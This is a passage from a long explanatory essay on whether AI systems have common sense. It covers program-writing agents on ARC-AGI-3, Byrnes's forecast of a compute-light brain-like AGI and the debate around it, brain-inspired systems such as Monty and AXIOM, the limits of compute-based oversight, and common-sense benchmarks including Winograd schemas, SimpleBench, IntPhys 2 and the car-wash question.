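### When a language model writes its own programs

Some systems solved these games by writing programs. On ARC Prize's community leaderboard, Sergey Rodionov's agent builds a model of each game in Python, checks it against what has happened, and uses it to plan. It scored 99.0% in July 2026 for $400, seven weeks before Astra's results. Another agent, by Ryan Brown, must find rules that explain everything it has seen before it can take another action, and it scored 99.9%. As of late November, the highest entry was a similar system, with a reported score of 100%.

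These scores are weaker evidence than Astra's because the agents' developers reported them and they come from public games that anyone could study in advance. Other agents that wrote programs got 20% or 38%, so writing code doesn't guarantee success. Even so, the best agents did what supporters of program synthesis had recommended, at low cost.

Astra can work this way too. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote separate tools to find routes, handle combat, and predict guards' movements in a maze-like game. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what it saw.

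A language model that writes and runs code is a neurosymbolic system by the usual definition. The network writes a program, and an interpreter runs it with explicit variables and exact rules. Marcus made this argument in July 2025, when he wrote that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI. He can fairly claim that the strongest systems now use the kind of tool he recommended while others expected larger networks to be enough.

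Supporters of scaling can claim that nobody had to design the symbolic part around the task. The interpreter is ordinary software, and the network learned from data and reinforcement learning what code to write and when to run it. This fits Sutton's lesson, because a Python interpreter has no built-in ideas about objects or space.

Astra's main scores are harder for Marcus to explain, because the model had no code interpreter in those tests. It still wrote its notes in symbols, inventing a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", and recording the rules as logical statements. A transformer can therefore learn to create and use symbols without an engine built for the purpose. OpenAI keeps the model's reasoning hidden, so it is unclear whether the network handles symbols exactly or only well enough for these games.

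An outside interpreter still offers reliability, because it applies a rule the same way on the thousandth step as on the first, whereas a network may drift from the rule. But the rule also has to be right. In a game, the agent can check it by comparing its predictions with the next frame. A robot that wrote a program to predict whether a glass will survive a fall would have to estimate the inputs, such as the thickness of the glass, from what it sees. If the estimates were poor, even a perfectly executed program would give the wrong answer.

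## The case for a simple brain-like algorithm that needs little compute

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects neither larger language models nor hybrids built around them to reach general intelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that the human brain runs a learning algorithm nobody has worked out, and that whoever does so will need very little hardware to build AGI. His argument has four steps:

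1. The human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out nearly blank.
2. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, which is small.
3. That design, hardly changed since people lived on the African savanna, invented farming, science and rockets.
4. So a compact algorithm for general intelligence exists, and nobody has discovered it yet.

If Byrnes is right, a machine will pick up common sense from experience, as a child does, so nobody will have to supply it. He counts a system as AGI only if it could found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help.

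### How uniform and how simple the brain is

Byrnes describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Experiments on ferrets support the idea that one kind of tissue can learn many things. Around 2000, Mriganka Sur's team at MIT rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

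The cortex is only approximately uniform. Its fourth layer is thick in the visual cortex and almost absent in the motor cortex. The cortex also works closely with other parts of the brain. One reader of Byrnes's post, who had modelled the basal ganglia, deep structures that help select actions, thought that the cortex seems to do roughly what a transformer does, so AGI might be a language model with a few extra parts. Byrnes thinks AI researchers already know the useful methods that the other parts of the brain use, such as temporal-difference learning.

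Another reader doubted that the algorithm is still undiscovered, and quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who believes machine learning has already found many of the cortex's secrets. The reader also noted that several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba, match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that scale matters more than design. But these networks all learn by predicting text, so they may share a weakness.

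According to the genome argument, the description of the brain can be no longer than the genome. The whole genome fits in less than a gigabyte, and a commenter estimated that the part that codes for the brain takes up about one megabyte. A megabyte is still as long as a 500-page book, with room for many separate inventions. A short description can also be hard to find, like the combination to a safe. And a genome relies on living cells to read it, so a programmer would have to replace some of what the cells do.

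Byrnes's third step is good evidence that general intelligence doesn't need a new design for every skill. But inventing science took many brains over hundreds of generations, each generation teaching the next. Readers have suggested that successive language models could do the same if each one's discoveries went into its successor's training data. Byrnes expects such models would also pass on their mistakes and get worse over time.

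*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, offers a rival explanation of why people learn from so little. It proposes that brains are enormous networks that learn in large steps from a small, varied and carefully filtered set of experiences, and that artificial networks could be trained the same way. If so, AI may need a different way to train very large networks, which is nearly the opposite of a simple algorithm that needs little compute.

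### Where Byrnes's numbers come from

Byrnes presents his figures as guesses.

| Guess | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| One gaming graphics card is enough to train human-level AGI | His view of which computations the brain performs |
| Training takes 1,000 times less compute than language models used in 2022 | The same view, set against an estimate of the compute behind GPT-4 |
| 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the first impressive result from superintelligence | The simple core of intelligence, and a comparison with AlphaZero |
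| AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away (as of 2025) | The speed of past advances and his impression of current research |

The first two do not quite agree. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 calculations, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. A fast gaming card performs roughly 10^14 a second and would need

2 × 10^22 / 10^14 = 2 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 6 years

Byrnes says that one card might take "many months", so he must have an even smaller total amount of compute in mind. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

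A commenter roughly estimates that a human brain performs 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, which is 15 times Byrnes's figure. Renting that much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025, so a small company could afford the training even if Byrnes's figure is 15 times too low. Memory is a more serious difficulty. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections between neurons, and a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory has one byte for every 3,000 of them. One card is therefore enough only if most of those connections store nothing that matters for intelligence.

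Byrnes bases his guess of 0 to 30 person-years on how he thinks such a system would learn. A language model gets human knowledge easily by imitating text, but then has trouble going beyond it. A brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding, much as AlphaZero started from random moves, and he thinks a system that could get that far could keep going. Developers could then add neurons, run it faster and have many copies work together. They could also draw on some 100,000 neuroscience papers whose details would now make sense. The forecast *AI 2027* allows for millions of person-years of research over the same stretch. Byrnes estimates that it would take two years or less of calendar time, and thinks it might happen within a single training run.

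As a reason AGI might arrive soon, he points out that language models went from nothing to GPT-4 in five years. But he also thinks AGI could take decades, because a hard idea can take that long to find.

### Four objections that Byrnes answers

One objection is that somebody would have found a much better method by now if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technology are rare, but he lists a few that could have come years earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. His better example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem that has carried a million-dollar prize for decades and may still have an elegant solution. These cases show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but they also make it harder to predict that someone will find this one soon. As a commenter observed, neuroscientists have long studied the brain without identifying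 its core algorithm.

Others expect language models to reach superintelligence before any rival design is ready. Byrnes replies that they never will, whatever training or tools developers add, but he says he won't argue for this in the post, which leaves the most important disagreement unresolved. He gave his reasons in 2026, and they mainly concern continual learning.

One objection is that a new method would be just another kind of machine learning. He answers that kinds of machine learning differ a great deal, and cites OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling, in which transformers and an older type of network improved along different curves as they grew. The reply is fair, but it shows only that a new algorithm could have a different curve, and gives no reason to expect it to need a thousand times less compute.

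The last objection is that AI systems will discover the new method themselves, so it will arrive as part of a gradual trend. Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, like a search engine or a programming library. He also cares more about what happens after the discovery than about who makes it. The second answer is stronger, because an algorithm that needs little compute would pose much the same dangers whoever found it. But if AI systems do more of the research than he expects, the algorithm could arrive sooner, and powerful language models would already have changed the world by then.

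### Greenblatt's case for slower progress

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the early program search for the ARC-AGI puzzles, replied to Byrnes in a comment that he expects an inefficient version of any new method to come first. It might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and developers would run it in the data centres they already have. He thinks somebody would train a system that automates large parts of AI research, using a much larger cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

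He also doubts that a simple core would make development quick. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers took many years to get from the basic idea to today's systems. Developers could also combine a brain-like method with imitation of human data, or connect it to a language model, which would produce useful but limited systems along the way. Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder the new method, just as someone who automatically repeated whatever she heard in a given situation would be less likely to stop and ask what it meant.

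Go offers some numbers. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to above the best in roughly 25 hours of training. That looks like support for Byrnes. But Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in compute moved such programs up by two to four standard deviations of human skill. From a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one is about 5.5 standard deviations, which he takes to require 30 to 300 times as much compute. For future AI at the level of top humans he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase:

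10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 40,000 times as much compute

If Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 calculations produced a skilled human-level system, the superhuman one would need about 8 × 10^26, which is 40 times what GPT-4 used and far too many for ten chips.

Another commenter argued that because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps, the brain's algorithm probably consists of many improvements that were each useful alone. If researchers had perhaps 20 of them to discover, they would build weaker systems for years before they had a strong one. A third commenter replied that copying a finished machine may not produce weaker working systems along the way. Someone who takes a steam engine apart and rebuilds it piece by piece may see it do nothing until the last piece is in place.

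Byrnes replies that he starts counting only when the new method does impressive things that language models can't. This makes his claim easier to defend but less surprising. As language models improve, the new method has to be more capable to count as impressive, so it is closer to superintelligence when the count starts. Years of visible, expensive progress could come before that point without contradicting his forecast.

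In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026, he looked for support in the history of language models. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this split:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. He infers that researchers quickly get close to the best version of a method, which his forecast requires. He warns that he has never trained a language model and that the comparison is weak evidence. By the same estimate, a thousandfold gain from a new algorithm would be very unusual.

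### Whether a system that imitates can learn to keep learning

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) gives Byrnes's main reason for ruling out language models. Suppose a reinforcement learning system learns the video game Breakout from scratch over a million updates to its parameters. Developers train a transformer to predict the system's moves, then freeze the transformer and ask it to keep improving as the other system would. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those updates without changing its own parameters. Byrnes thinks it can only imitate levels of play that were in its training data.

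Byrnes applies this to ideas with a second thought experiment. Developers train a language model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then give it textbooks on the subject. A student would need weeks to learn the material, because she couldn't understand eigenvectors until she understood matrix multiplication, and her brain would change as she worked, while the model's parameters would stay the same. Each time the model generates a token, the textbooks and its own notes pass through the same number of layers, which Byrnes considers too few to build one unfamiliar concept on another. He predicts that the model could not solve problems that go beyond the books.

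A reader replied that a model can get around this limit by writing notes. A conclusion reached in the last layer can become a written sentence, which the first layer receives at the next step, and reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations it can easily use. Byrnes answered that such notes are only a longer textbook. Another reader pointed out that the limit on the number of steps comes from the transformer, regardless of the training method. A network that carried more of its internal state forward might avoid the limit, so the problem that Byrnes's title attributes to imitation is at least partly one of design.

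Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when he proposed it. GPT-6 Astra has since learned unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games from its own notes and history, which counts against a broad version of his claim. This is weaker evidence against the narrow version, because the games have far fewer layers of interlocking concepts than linear algebra.

Developers can also change the parameters. In February 2026 Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small set of adjustments to a language model's parameters. Byrnes doesn't count this as "real" continual learning, by which he means open-ended understanding of new ideas. He accepts that a program might achieve continual learning by repeatedly gathering data and retraining a model, though the learning would then come from that loop and not from imitation.

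Many developers are aiming for less than that. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) says the field mostly treats continual learning as a matter of managing what is in a model's context. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, although one model it discusses, Kimi K2.5, keeps bringing up irrelevant notes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks continual learning may be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas, who predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

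Byrnes revised his view somewhat in an interview that February. He admitted that language models had become more capable than he would have guessed, and he stopped using the word "plateau", since chess programs also keep improving without becoming generally intelligent. He still expects language models to fail where new ideas have to build on other new ideas over months. He said that millions of them sealed in a data centre for thousands of years would not produce anything like human science.

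Two of his examples are closer to common sense. People who pack groceries every day develop a feel for what goes where, and he considers this as much an example of continual learning as mathematics. He also predicted that a fast language model that could not use reinforcement learning would still be bad at controlling an oddly shaped robot after a month of practice. Engineers could test that prediction much sooner than the one about the sealed data centre.

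In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), Byrnes maintains that reinforcement learning adds comparatively little to what models learn by imitation, even though developers now use a lot of it. Imitation provides information with every token, while reinforcement learning may provide only one score for a whole attempt. In the interview he cited a study in which a model without reinforcement learning could usually find, within 1,000 tries, an answer that the trained model gave on its first try. Choosing one answer from 1,000 takes about ten bits of information (2^10 = 1,024). He cautioned that outside researchers may not know the companies' best methods. Ten bits can also matter a great deal in practice, for example when a robot has to carry a glass and would break too many if it needed 1,000 tries.

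### What brain-inspired systems have achieved

Byrnes calls existing simulations of the cortex unimpressive toys. Monty, the Thousand Brains Project's software, is among the most developed brain-inspired systems. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested it on 77 simulated household objects, such as mugs and tools. Monty had to identify each object and its orientation while seeing only a small patch at a time. Recognition was faster when several modules looked at different patches and voted.

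The team compared Monty with a vision transformer, which processes images. Monty needed fewer views of each object and far less computation to learn. When the objects came one after another, Monty retained what it had learned about the earlier ones, while the transformer lost most of what it had learned about them. This is continual learning, but of a narrow kind, because each object was still and alone, and the test did not cover predicting what would happen if an object fell.

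AXIOM, from the company Verses AI, comes closer to prediction. It uses active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that an agent chooses actions it expects to bring about the results it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. AXIOM divides each image into objects, sorts them into types, and learns simple rules for how they move and interact. It adds a rule when no existing one fits an event, and regularly merges redundant rules. It does not pass errors backwards through a deep network.

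*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) tested a system of the same name on ten simple video games, giving it 10,000 steps to learn each one. The system scored at least as well as two strong reinforcement learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3 (an earlier version of Dreamer 4). It had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million.

The team designed the games itself, with plain coloured shapes that suit a system built to look for objects. It also gave AXIOM the assumption that the world consists of objects that move in simple ways, which the other systems had to learn. So the result fits the view that people learn quickly because they already know a lot. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes this argument about teenagers learning to drive. Byrnes agreed that comparing them with self-driving cars is unfair, but said his own point was that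 AGI does not exist yet.

Both systems are much narrower than a language model. They show that a learner can manage with little data and compute when its task is narrow and its built-in assumptions suit that task. Byrnes's case requires an algorithm that can do this in every domain a person can master, without assumptions tailored to each one.

### Oversight that counts data centres

Governments can watch the largest AI projects partly because those projects need enormous data centres. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A system trained with Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 would use one five-hundredth of that. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train one once the method is known, so a list of large data centres would miss nearly all of them. He also thinks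 no government will manage to restrict the research that leads there, which consists of small models and public papers.

Testing would become harder too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that companies now train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then release it. If a system keeps learning after release, a test shows only what it could do when it was tested. Byrnes adds that the kind of AI he describes might never have an early public release, because its developers would need little money and could spend their time improving it.

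Adam Marblestone is also interested in learning from the brain, but he thinks brain-based designs could be more dangerous than language models, because a system that develops its goals from rewards lacks the starting point that language models get from human writing. Byrnes expects such a system to be ruthless unless somebody works out how to give it something like human kindness.

The amount of warning would depend largely on whether Greenblatt's objection is right. If the first working version needs a huge cluster, regulators could detect it with the present kind of oversight, and they might have a year or more before anyone could train a similar system on a few chips.

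## How well today's models do on tests of common sense

Supporters and critics of scaling both cite test scores. Models have matched or nearly matched people on one common-sense test after another, but each time researchers have soon found easy questions that the same models get wrong.

### The Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test built from ordinary sentences, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Readers know at once that "it" means the trophy. If the last word is "small" instead, "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the reader has to know how objects fit into containers. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair in his 1972 thesis.

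Levesque's 2011 paper offered the schemas as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Judges in Turing competitions had sometimes picked very simple chatbots as winners. The paired sentences were meant to make simple tricks useless. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it does no better than guessing. People get about 95% right. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by word association, such as one in which a race car passes a school bus because "it" was going fast.

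*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how programs came to do well on the test. In a 2016 competition, the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 similar pronoun problems. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the original schemas, 57.1%, to 2018. The best score rose to 72.5% by May 2019 and 90.1% by November. The successful programs were language models trained on a huge amount of text and then on similar puzzles.

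Some researchers had expected this. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without making a machine understand anything. Ed Hovy guessed that a smart graduate student could solve the schemas, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

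Kocijan, Davis and their co-authors, who include Gary Marcus, conclude that solving Winograd schemas does not show that a system has common sense. About 14% of the sentences turned out to be solvable by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and "repaired" goes with "roof" much more often than with "tree". Other researchers attributed models' high scores to lenient scoring and to answers that had leaked into the training text, and the scores dropped significantly when they corrected for such problems. Models that picked the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation.

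These are good reasons to distrust the test, but its creators had believed that a system able to solve it would have much broader knowledge. They now admit the sceptics were right. Anyone who proposes a new test as proof of common sense should expect the same objections once a model passes it.

### WinoGrande, HellaSwag and PIQA

Davis could write only about three schemas an hour, so other researchers paid large numbers of people online to write questions.

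- **WinoGrande** has about 44,000 sentences in the style of Winograd's. Its developers used an algorithm to remove those that a program could solve from statistical patterns in the wording.
- **HellaSwag** gives the start of a video caption or a how-to article and asks for the most plausible continuation. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the developers kept those that fooled other models but not people.
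- **PIQA** names an everyday goal and asks which of two methods would work. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) puts its size at 21,000 questions, many of which turn on an object's shape, material or intended use.

| Test | People | Best model at release (2019) | Unicorn (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 94% | 79% | 87% |
| HellaSwag | 96% | 47% | 94% |
| PIQA | 95% | 77% | 90% |

In 2023 GPT-4 scored 95% on HellaSwag, about the same as people, and 87.5% on WinoGrande. Kocijan and colleagues say that many WinoGrande questions are flawed, which may explain part of the remaining gap with people.

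Davis surveyed 139 common-sense benchmarks in 2023. He concluded that they were often flawed and left many aspects of common sense untested, so nobody had a reliable way to measure how much of it AI systems had. Some official answers are wrong or debatable, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer. Even experts make such mistakes. Davis once misread a sentence he was considering for a test question, about a modern novelist who found letters from a Victorian writer to "his" great-great-grandmother. He took "his" to mean the Victorian's instead of the novelist's, although hardly anyone can write to their own great-great-grandmother.

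Another flaw is that models may score well by picking up patterns in the wording that have nothing to do with its meaning, according to *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022). The paper adds that researchers built many of these tests ad hoc, without a theory of what common sense includes. Published questions can also leak into training text, as LeCun's table example may have done.

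Human scores can be misleading too. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models understand simple statements less well than people do. It argues that the earlier work overestimated human performance and underestimated the models' performance, and that both had trouble with questions that invite a reasonable inference.

### Trick questions, hidden objects and chain reactions

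SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes a test of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of which include a trick. In one published example, Beth is frying an egg and drops several ice cubes into the pan each minute, and the question is how many whole ice cubes are left after three minutes. The answer is zero because the ice melts, although the question includes enough information to do some arithmetic.

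On SimpleBench, people averaged 83.7%. The best model in late 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% a year later, and by November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached 81.9%. The remaining gap of two points means little, because the human average comes from nine people, who according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* answered only some of the questions. SimpleBench's developers chose questions that were hard for the models of the time, so the early scores probably made those models look worse at everyday reasoning than they were.

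Models do much worse with video. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests them on four things that babies learn early: hidden objects continue to exist, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and cannot pass through each other. Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either goes straight on or changes direction. Going straight on is physically possible only without the brick, and changing direction only with it, so a model cannot succeed by learning that one kind of movement looks odd.

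The majority vote of three people was correct for 96.4% of the videos. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 55.6% and Meta's V-JEPA 2 got 57.5%, while guessing gives 50%. The team counted only each model's best run. V-JEPA 2 doesn't answer questions, so the team compared its prediction errors across videos, expecting larger errors for the impossible ones.

Its predecessor, V-JEPA, scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys, which used simpler scenes, but only 53.8% on IntPhys 2. LeCun's preferred design, like language models, may therefore do well on one test without doing well on the next. Part of the problem may be memory, since objects in the new videos stay hidden for longer and some models can process only 16 frames at a time. These scores are from 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since.

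Other physics tests from that period gave mixed results. In *WorldBench* (2026), which covers topics such as motion and support, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 49.7%, slightly better than chance. In *PhysicsMind* (2026), scores ranged from 25%, the level of guessing, to 85%. GPT-5 did best on balance points and levers, but another OpenAI model, o4-mini, did best on Newton's first law.

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026), the newest physics test, covers 30 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The models were shown drawings of ramps, seesaws, pendulums and dominoes and had to predict who would die if someone pushed the first ball. The drawings come in pairs that differ in one measurement, which decides whether one person lives. In one pair, a ball drops into the bucket of a spiked seesaw above a person lying on the ground. The seesaw tips if the counterweight is 1.25 squares wide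 but not if it is 1.5 squares wide.

In each pair of drawings, one person's fate changes. The leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI predicted that person's fate correctly in at most 75% of drawings, and giving the same answer for both drawings would score 50%. They got everyone's fate right in both drawings for at most 40% of pairs. Ferrara gives no human score, and many people would probably do badly too, because the drawings differ only slightly and some outcomes depend on speeds that a still picture can't show. That makes the test closer to a physics exam than to a test of what a five-year-old knows about a falling glass. It does show that a model can describe a scene fluently and still predict the wrong outcome.

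Household tasks also require a model to act on its predictions. Anthropic reports that a general chat model with no robotics training can, on a good run, pick a plate off a counter and put it on a stove, or slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze. The model is much less reliable than a person, who can move the plate nearly every time. The models cannot control a humanoid robot without a separate system that has already learned how to move it.

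### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 somebody asked online whether to walk or drive to a car wash only 50 metres from home when you need your car washed. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the person who posted the question had tried it on ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity, and all four said to walk.

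In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question once, and 11 said drive. He then asked each model ten more times. Five said drive every time, 33 never did, and 15 varied. Wunderlich works for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models and tools for improving their answers, so it benefits from showing that the models are unreliable. However, he also had 10,000 people choose between the same two answers, and 71.5% said drive, fewer than he had expected.

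A correct answer to this question can also be misleading. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model might say "drive" only because it generally prefers to drive. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions, called CORE-100, in which a small change removes the hidden requirement. For example, a person who is moving a couch needs a vehicle, but a person who is moving a lamp can carry it. They measured how much the change affects the answer:

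selectivity = P(cautious answer, requirement applies) − P(cautious answer, requirement removed)

The cautious answer is the one the requirement calls for, such as using a vehicle. A model that always gives this answer is right whenever the requirement applies, but its selectivity is zero.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
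| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Nine of the ten models that the team tested in July 2026 were less selective than the raters. The raters' score is probably a little too high, because their answers helped decide which questions stayed in the test. Models did worst when some object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. This result matters because the original car wash question has probably been in training data since it went viral. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, says in IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the original question no longer works as a test because models have learned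 it.

### Why models fail easy questions

A model might tell someone to walk to the car wash because it doesn't know that the car must be there, or because it knows this but doesn't use it. Or it might have answered the more common question about short distances, as a hurried person does. These explanations predict different results when researchers change how they ask the question.

| Explanation | What should happen |
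|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model also fails when someone asks about the fact directly |
| Knowledge not applied | It is right about the fact when asked directly, but keeps failing the task |
| Inattention | Its mistakes come and go, and more reasoning makes them rarer |

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, a test of 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. The requests include numbers and steps that make them look like ordinary planning problems. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, but it pointed out the problem and refused to continue only 54.8% of the time. Adding more numbers to the requests made the models do worse.

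Sometimes a model noticed the problem but went along with the request anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this 44% of the time. The team retested four models on such cases, asking about the underlying fact without the planning task. The models answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases, so in those they had the knowledge but had not applied it. The follow-up did not include cases in which a model never noticed the problem, so missing knowledge could still explain some of those.

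Repeated trials of the car-wash question suggest that models fail it for two different reasons. The 15 models whose answers varied between attempts show what looks like occasional carelessness, and one of them, GPT-5, did about as well as people, with seven correct answers out of ten. But 33 models were wrong every time, which is hard to explain that way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 even stated that an automatic car wash would need the car, but still recommended walking.

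Extra reasoning helps some models. Chris Hay, another IBM scientist, says the models that fail are mostly small or have their "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results partly support him. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it, but Kimi K2 was right only twice even with reasoning. When Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step, the models' selectivity changed by about 0.01 at most. Some of those models may already have been reasoning by default, so the instruction may have added little.

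Rewording the question made little difference in another of Li's experiments. The team measured how strongly seven freely downloadable models preferred walking to driving, using six versions of the car-wash question. Six of the models preferred walking in every version. The team then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with questions about going out for coffee, where walking is sensible if the café is near:

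preference for walking to the car wash ≈ preference for walking to the café − a roughly constant amount

The six models switched from walking to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, whereas a model that treated the car as a requirement would recommend driving at any distance. The need for the car influenced their answers, but a short enough distance outweighed it. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but only because it had little preference for walking at any distance. When Wunderlich asked it, it recommended walking nine times out of ten.

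The text around a question can also determine whether a model gives an answer it is capable of giving. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly 100 times out of 100 when told to reason in a set order. With the same instructions inside the long prompt of a real product, it was right between 0% and 30% of the time. The model could clearly answer the question, but a company relying on it with the long prompt would still usually get the wrong advice.

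Wu and colleagues found that warning models to check for hidden requirements raised scores substantially. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. On Li's paired questions, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering made it no better at spotting real requirements and more likely to apply ones that weren't there. An AI grader that had been told about the requirement made the same mistake, marking 95 of 96 correct answers wrong when the requirement no longer applied.

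Ferrara's hints suggest a different weakness in physics, where models could finish the deciding calculation but seldom set it up without help. Telling a model which step of the chain reaction decides the outcome helped little, so inattention is not the main problem. Giving the exact positions in words also helped little, so the models had not simply misread the picture. When Ferrara wrote out the calculation and the numbers it needed, the leading models were right 80% to 92% of the time about the person whose fate changes. This suggests that they lack a skill more than a fact, although the hint included some numbers that were not visible in the drawing.

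The best explanation for the car-wash failures, at least in models that fail consistently, is therefore that the models have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it. This is still a failure of common sense by Brachman and Levesque's definition, which requires using the right everyday knowledge without being asked to.

### What a passed test or a new failure shows

Supporters of scaling can point to steady progress. The top score on SimpleBench nearly doubled in two years, and Wu and colleagues found that the models with the best general reasoning also avoided the most traps. But newer models differ from older ones in much more than size. On WorldBench, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 beat the 72-billion-parameter version. In Li's distance experiment, the preference for walking did not fall steadily as models got larger.

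The belief that common sense is arriving would be hard to defend if models kept improving on published tests but not on new, private ones that people find just as easy. A good private test would use paired questions like Li's, so that a model could not succeed by always being cautious. V-JEPA's result on IntPhys 2 is a small example of this pattern. One new test is not enough, though, because it may be harder for reasons that have little to do with common sense, such as requiring a longer memory.

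Critics draw the opposite conclusion from each new failure. Latapie, who expects scaling to level off, thinks partial success on a test that requires common sense is worth more than a perfect score on one that doesn't. But a failure that researchers went looking for is weak evidence of how often a model fails. Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had failed and rewrote those it handled too easily, and they say their test does not measure how common such failures are. If a model correctly answers 99% of a million everyday questions, a critic could still build a test from the 10,000 it got wrong, and the model would score zero on it.

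More than a quarter of the people in Wunderlich's test told the driver to walk, and nobody concludes that they lack common sense. To prove that models lack it, critics would have to show that models fail where people rarely do, and keep failing when someone rewords the question or gives them more time. The IntPhys 2 videos came closest to showing this for 2025 models.

The claim that models have no common sense would be hard to defend if a model matched people on several new tests at its first attempt. For a fair result, critics would have to write the questions without first trying them on any model. Some tests should also give the model a job and let the problem come up along the way, as with the cockroach in the wine glass.

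## Whether neural networks form stable models of the world

Test scores can't show whether a network has a world model, because a network can also get many answers right by using a large number of shortcuts. Researchers have therefore trained networks on small worlds whose rules they know completely, such as a board game or a street grid. They can then look inside the network for a representation of that world, or check whether the network's answers are consistent with each other.

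### A board inside a network that saw only moves

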